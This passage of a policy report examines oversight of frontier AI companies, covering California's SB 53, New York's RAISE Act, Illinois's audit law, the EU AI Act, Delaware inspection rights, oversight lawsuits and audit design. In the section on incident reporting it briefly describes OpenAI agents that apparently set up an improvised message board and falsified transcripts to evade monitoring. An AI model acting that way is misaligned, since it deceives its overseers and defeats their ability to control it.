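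Outsiders would learn more from a costly decision. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and nearly $70 billion of that is due within a year. If its directors delayed an important model for six months, Anthropic would still have to pay most of those bills. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Amodei promised at the opening of trading to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models are safe. METR had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If managers break Amodei's promise, the trustees can replace three directors, but they will then need a fourth vote.

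## Audits, disclosure duties and investors' rights to information

Anthropic's prospectus is the best public account of who controls the company. American securities law requires a prospectus from any company that offers shares to the public, whereas a private developer can keep most of this information to itself. Newer laws in three American states and the European Union require both public and private developers to disclose how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Outsiders can get these disclosures without suing, but few of them concern directors, internal investigations or dismissals.

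### Frameworks and incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions. All three apply to models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on large developers, which they define by a $500 million revenue threshold.

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it deals with catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of models the developer uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish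 a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

Only one of the ten subjects that a company must cover under SB 53 is governance. The company must describe its "internal governance practices" for carrying out the other nine, and it could do so in a paragraph that names a committee of managers. The law does not require a company to have independent directors or to tell the state when it investigates its chief executive.

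The law constrains a company more when its framework makes specific promises, because breaking them is a violation. If a developer's framework required a board committee to approve every release of a high-risk model, and managers released one without asking the committee, California's attorney general could seek a penalty without proving that the model was dangerous. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

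SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban could cover a public claim that directors had reviewed a model's safety. It probably would not cover a chief executive's private statements to directors, which were the subject of the old OpenAI board's complaint.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so many of the more than 80 cases OpenAI described to California's attorney general may not have qualified. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives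 its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' improvised message board and falsified transcripts might count as deception, though OpenAI could argue that the falsifications were small trials.

The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must report annually to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, but it will provide only anonymised totals.

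Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking regulator, will administer the act and can write further rules.

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must also file an ownership statement with this office. A private company has to list everyone who holds at least 5 percent, or did so in the past five years. This would cover the OpenAI Foundation and any investor with a stake that large. A listed company only has to name owners of 50 percent or more, which may leave out the people who control it. Anthropic's founders have 50.1 percent of the general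 vote through a single share, and it is unclear whether New York would treat that as a 50 percent interest.

### Illinois's annual audit

California and New York rely mainly on what AI companies report about themselves. In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which is the third state law of this kind and the first to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift away from self-reported compliance.

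The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

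The lead auditor must sign a report that assesses whether the developer has substantially complied and explains any material deviation. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest among the staff involved. If OpenAI had published the same information about the WilmerHale review, outsiders could have judged how independent it was.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists board oversight of catastrophic risk and procedures for escalating incidents among the controls a company might document. An auditor testing such a procedure at OpenAI could ask who received the warnings of 27 June and why they did not pass them on. No other American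 AI statute described here comes as close to checking whether directors are told about problems.

Even so, the audit covers only how a company follows the Act's rules on frameworks and risk reports. The auditor does not have to consider whether directors are independent of the chief executive. The Act protects safety staff from retaliation much as SB 53 does, but in a separate section that the audit does not cover. An auditor could therefore give OpenAI a clean report without looking at why it dismissed three safety researchers.

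The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself but must explain them. The state also gets a redacted copy, and the Act does not clearly entitle it to the full report. Because the Act sets no deadline for completing the first audit, the public may have to wait until 2029 for a report.

### California's auditors and the European Commission

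On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on outside assessments of AI. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country. McNerney, who wrote the bill, said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. As described, the two laws create a supply of recognised auditors, and Illinois creates demand for them. The laws address the auditors' independence, but not directly the independence of the directors whose company hires them.

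The European Commission has stronger powers than any of the three states. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, which could include a reply like the one California complained of.

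These powers also concern models, so the Commission could ask how OpenAI monitors its agents but would struggle to justify asking why directors had lost confidence in a chief executive. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 deals more directly with governance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make their board, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing systemic risk. They also agree to assign someone, such as the head of internal audit, to assure that body that the company's risk controls are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, but Meta refused to sign the code.

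| Law | Dates | Maximum penalty | What it covers of governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Whatever practices the company describes in its framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same, and the names of large owners |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Ownership statements from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The same as in New York | The same as in New York, and an auditor's view of internal controls |
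| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Little in the Act; board oversight and internal audit in the voluntary code |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion when it listed, and could pay a $3 million fine every day for a year with about 1 percent of that. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and such a lawsuit would hurt the company more by damaging its reputation than through the fine. The European maximum would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

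### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 deals with governance more directly than the state laws do. Its signatories, including OpenAI, agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If such a committee had heard from an auditor without going through the chief executive, it could have told OpenAI's old board much of what the board had to learn from Toner's and Sutskever's private conversations.

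But the accord is voluntary, and the government cannot penalise a company for ignoring it. In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments and linked them to the accord. None of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so they do not yet amount to an external audit of the company's controls.

The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if it requires independent audits that are at least as strict. Latham & Watkins note that President Trump signed an executive order in June setting up government reviews of new frontier models, but those reviews are also voluntary.

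A company that announces it is following the accord takes on some legal risk. If the announcement is false, a state could bring a claim for misleading business practices, the kind California has already brought against OpenAI. The announcement might also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk management. A company can avoid both risks by saying little about what it has done.

### Inspecting the company's records

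Shareholders can use section 220 of Delaware's corporate code to inspect company records, a right the public lacks. If they want to investigate possible wrongdoing, they must point to some credible evidence of it. They do not have to file a lawsuit first, but may have to go to court if the company refuses.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Before then, judges had sometimes ordered companies to hand over directors' emails. The code now lists what shareholders can normally get: the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials that directors received in connection with their decisions, recent financial statements, and a few other formal documents. A shareholder must describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. To get anything beyond the list,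 the shareholder must normally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary.

The change gives boards a reason to keep formal minutes, because if none exist, a court can order the company to produce substitutes such as emails. It also makes informal conversations harder to trace. If directors of OpenAI Group PBC discussed a dismissal by text message and then recorded a one-line decision in the minutes, an investor might get only the minutes.

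The list includes the questionnaires that directors and officers fill in about their independence. An investor in OpenAI Group PBC with a good reason to doubt a director's independence could ask for these forms, and might learn what the directors disclosed about their companies' dealings with OpenAI. The public might not see this information, because a company can insist on confidentiality before it hands over records.

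Section 220 is less useful for the OpenAI Foundation, which has no shareholders. Private companies may also ask employees and investors to waive their inspection rights in exchange for stock. Large investors often have contracts that entitle them to information, but they have little reason to share it with outsiders.

### Suing directors who failed to oversee

Investors who find evidence of failed oversight can bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that too many of its members could not consider the request impartially.

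Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have required proof in such cases that the directors acted in bad faith, and a bad outcome alone does not prove it. The directors must either have made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or have had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a claim of the first kind proceed over the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The complaint supported an inference that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Food safety was central to the business, so the directors could not leave it entirely to managers.

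Boeing shareholders made a similar argument after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. They had first used section 220 to obtain internal records. In 2021, after a judge let their main claim go ahead, they settled, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and appoint an ombudsperson for employees.

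An oversight claim would be harder to bring against OpenAI's directors. They have a safety committee, and its chair has testified that it twice asked for a release to be delayed, so a court would probably find that they made a real attempt at oversight. An investor would have to show that directors knew about warnings such as those of 27 June and deliberately did nothing. If nobody told them, they have a good defence. The investor could still argue that the reporting system was a sham, but one failure to pass on information would not prove it.

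A small investor could probably sue over failed oversight at a public benefit corporation, because the minimum stake is for suits over how the company balances profit and public benefit, which is a different duty. The investor would normally need to have owned shares at the time of the failure, so people who buy OpenAI shares after a listing would be too late to sue over any oversight failure in the summer of 2026.

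### What a share offering reveals

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, when its valuation was $852 billion, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). In a confidential filing, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review a draft that the public cannot read. The company must publish the documents at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic has already completed this process.

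Under the SEC's long-standing rules, a prospectus has to disclose several things that OpenAI has kept private:

- Which directors are independent, under a named standard, and what kinds of business relationships the board considered before deciding so.
- Transactions worth more than $120,000 in which a director, senior executive, large shareholder or close relative had a material interest, normally for the past three years.
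- The company's policy for reviewing and approving such transactions.
- Important lawsuits, known government proceedings and the main risks to the business.

The first item would require OpenAI to explain how it views directors whose own companies do business with it, such as Bret Taylor, David Vélez and Robin Vince. The third item should reveal at least the outline of the conflict-of-interest policy OpenAI announced in March 2024.

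The rule on related-party transactions has a gap. An insider who owns part of a supplier normally has no reportable interest in the company's deal with it if the company's insiders together hold less than 10 percent of the supplier and have no other stake in the deal. If OpenAI's insiders, including Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo, together hold less than 10 percent of Cerebras, OpenAI's prospectus might not have to list the Cerebras contract as a related-party transaction. The prospectus would still have to mention D'Angelo's holding if the board considered it when judging his independence.

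A prospectus is more reliable than a press release because the people responsible for it can be sued. Investors who buy shares in the offering can seek compensation for a material misstatement or omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors are personally liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. If Taylor wanted to repeat in a prospectus that the board has full confidence in Altman, OpenAI's lawyers would have to consider whether leaving out WilmerHale's reasons made the statement misleading.

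Companies respond to this liability by listing every risk they can think of. A warning that the interests of founders and other shareholders "may" differ protects the company in court, but a reader can't tell from it whether those interests have differed. Readers usually learn more from the sections on transactions and directors' relationships, which contain names and amounts.

A listed company must report the departure of a chief executive or a director within four business days, but it does not have to explain why it dismissed a chief executive. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director has sent about it. If such a rule had applied to OpenAI's nonprofit in November 2023, Toner and McCauley could have put their reasons for leaving on the public record in a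 letter. The rule covers Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. It would cover OpenAI Group PBC after a listing, but not the resignation of a director who sits only on the Foundation's board, such as Paul Christiano.

### Internal audit, and who should pay an auditor

Investors and regulators mostly see a company's records months after the events they describe. The internal audit team that Schuett proposes would give directors information throughout the year. Many banks and other listed companies already have such a team, often as part of what auditors call the Three Lines Model.

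The first line is the managers who make and run the product and are responsible for its risks. At an AI company, they would include the people who train models. The second line is specialists, such as a security or safety team, who help those managers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors are the third line. They do not build or approve anything, so they can examine the other two lines without reviewing their own work.

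For example, auditors at OpenAI could have picked ten suspicious events from the past quarter and traced how staff responded to each. If they had found employees letting agents continue after security alerts, they could have told the directors without asking a manager's permission. Schuett also sees internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. An auditor can read the relevant logs and messages, but a director who receives an anonymous complaint usually cannot do so alone.

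Senior managers could capture an internal audit team. Schuett also concedes that such a team slows work down and depends on its members' ability to spot bad practice. Having one guarantees little, as Wells Fargo had a chief auditor during its sales scandal. To make capture less likely, the board's audit committee could hire and dismiss the chief auditor, set the team's budget and meet its head without executives present. Internal auditors would still be employees whose shares might lose value if they reported a serious problem.

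Outside auditors avoid some of these pressures, but under the Illinois law the developer chooses and pays them, just as OpenAI chose and paid WilmerHale. The Act bans fees that depend on the result, but it does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Few firms will be qualified at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack auditing experience, as Latham & Watkins point out. There are also few large developers to work for, so an auditor with five clients may lose a fifth of its income if one leaves.

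*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) suggests that auditors report less truthfully when the companies they audit choose and pay them. The field experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution. Repeat checks would be harder to arrange for AI companies, because the quality of safety controls is harder to measure than emissions, but auditors could still be assigned at random and paid centrally.

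Competition between auditors could make the problem worse. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers would join voluntarily and, in return, get protection from some lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Ball wants these bodies to look at the whole company, including its internal processes, because models change too quickly to be a good basis for regulation. Their reviews could cover the governance questions that most current laws leave out. But a developer free to choose its certifier has a reason to choose the most lenient. Ball acknowledges the risk of a "race to the bottom" and relies on government oversight of the certifiers to prevent it.

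Illinois could reduce the conflict without a new source of money. SB 315 already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering the Act. Legislators could add the auditors' fees to those costs and let the state assign auditors to companies.
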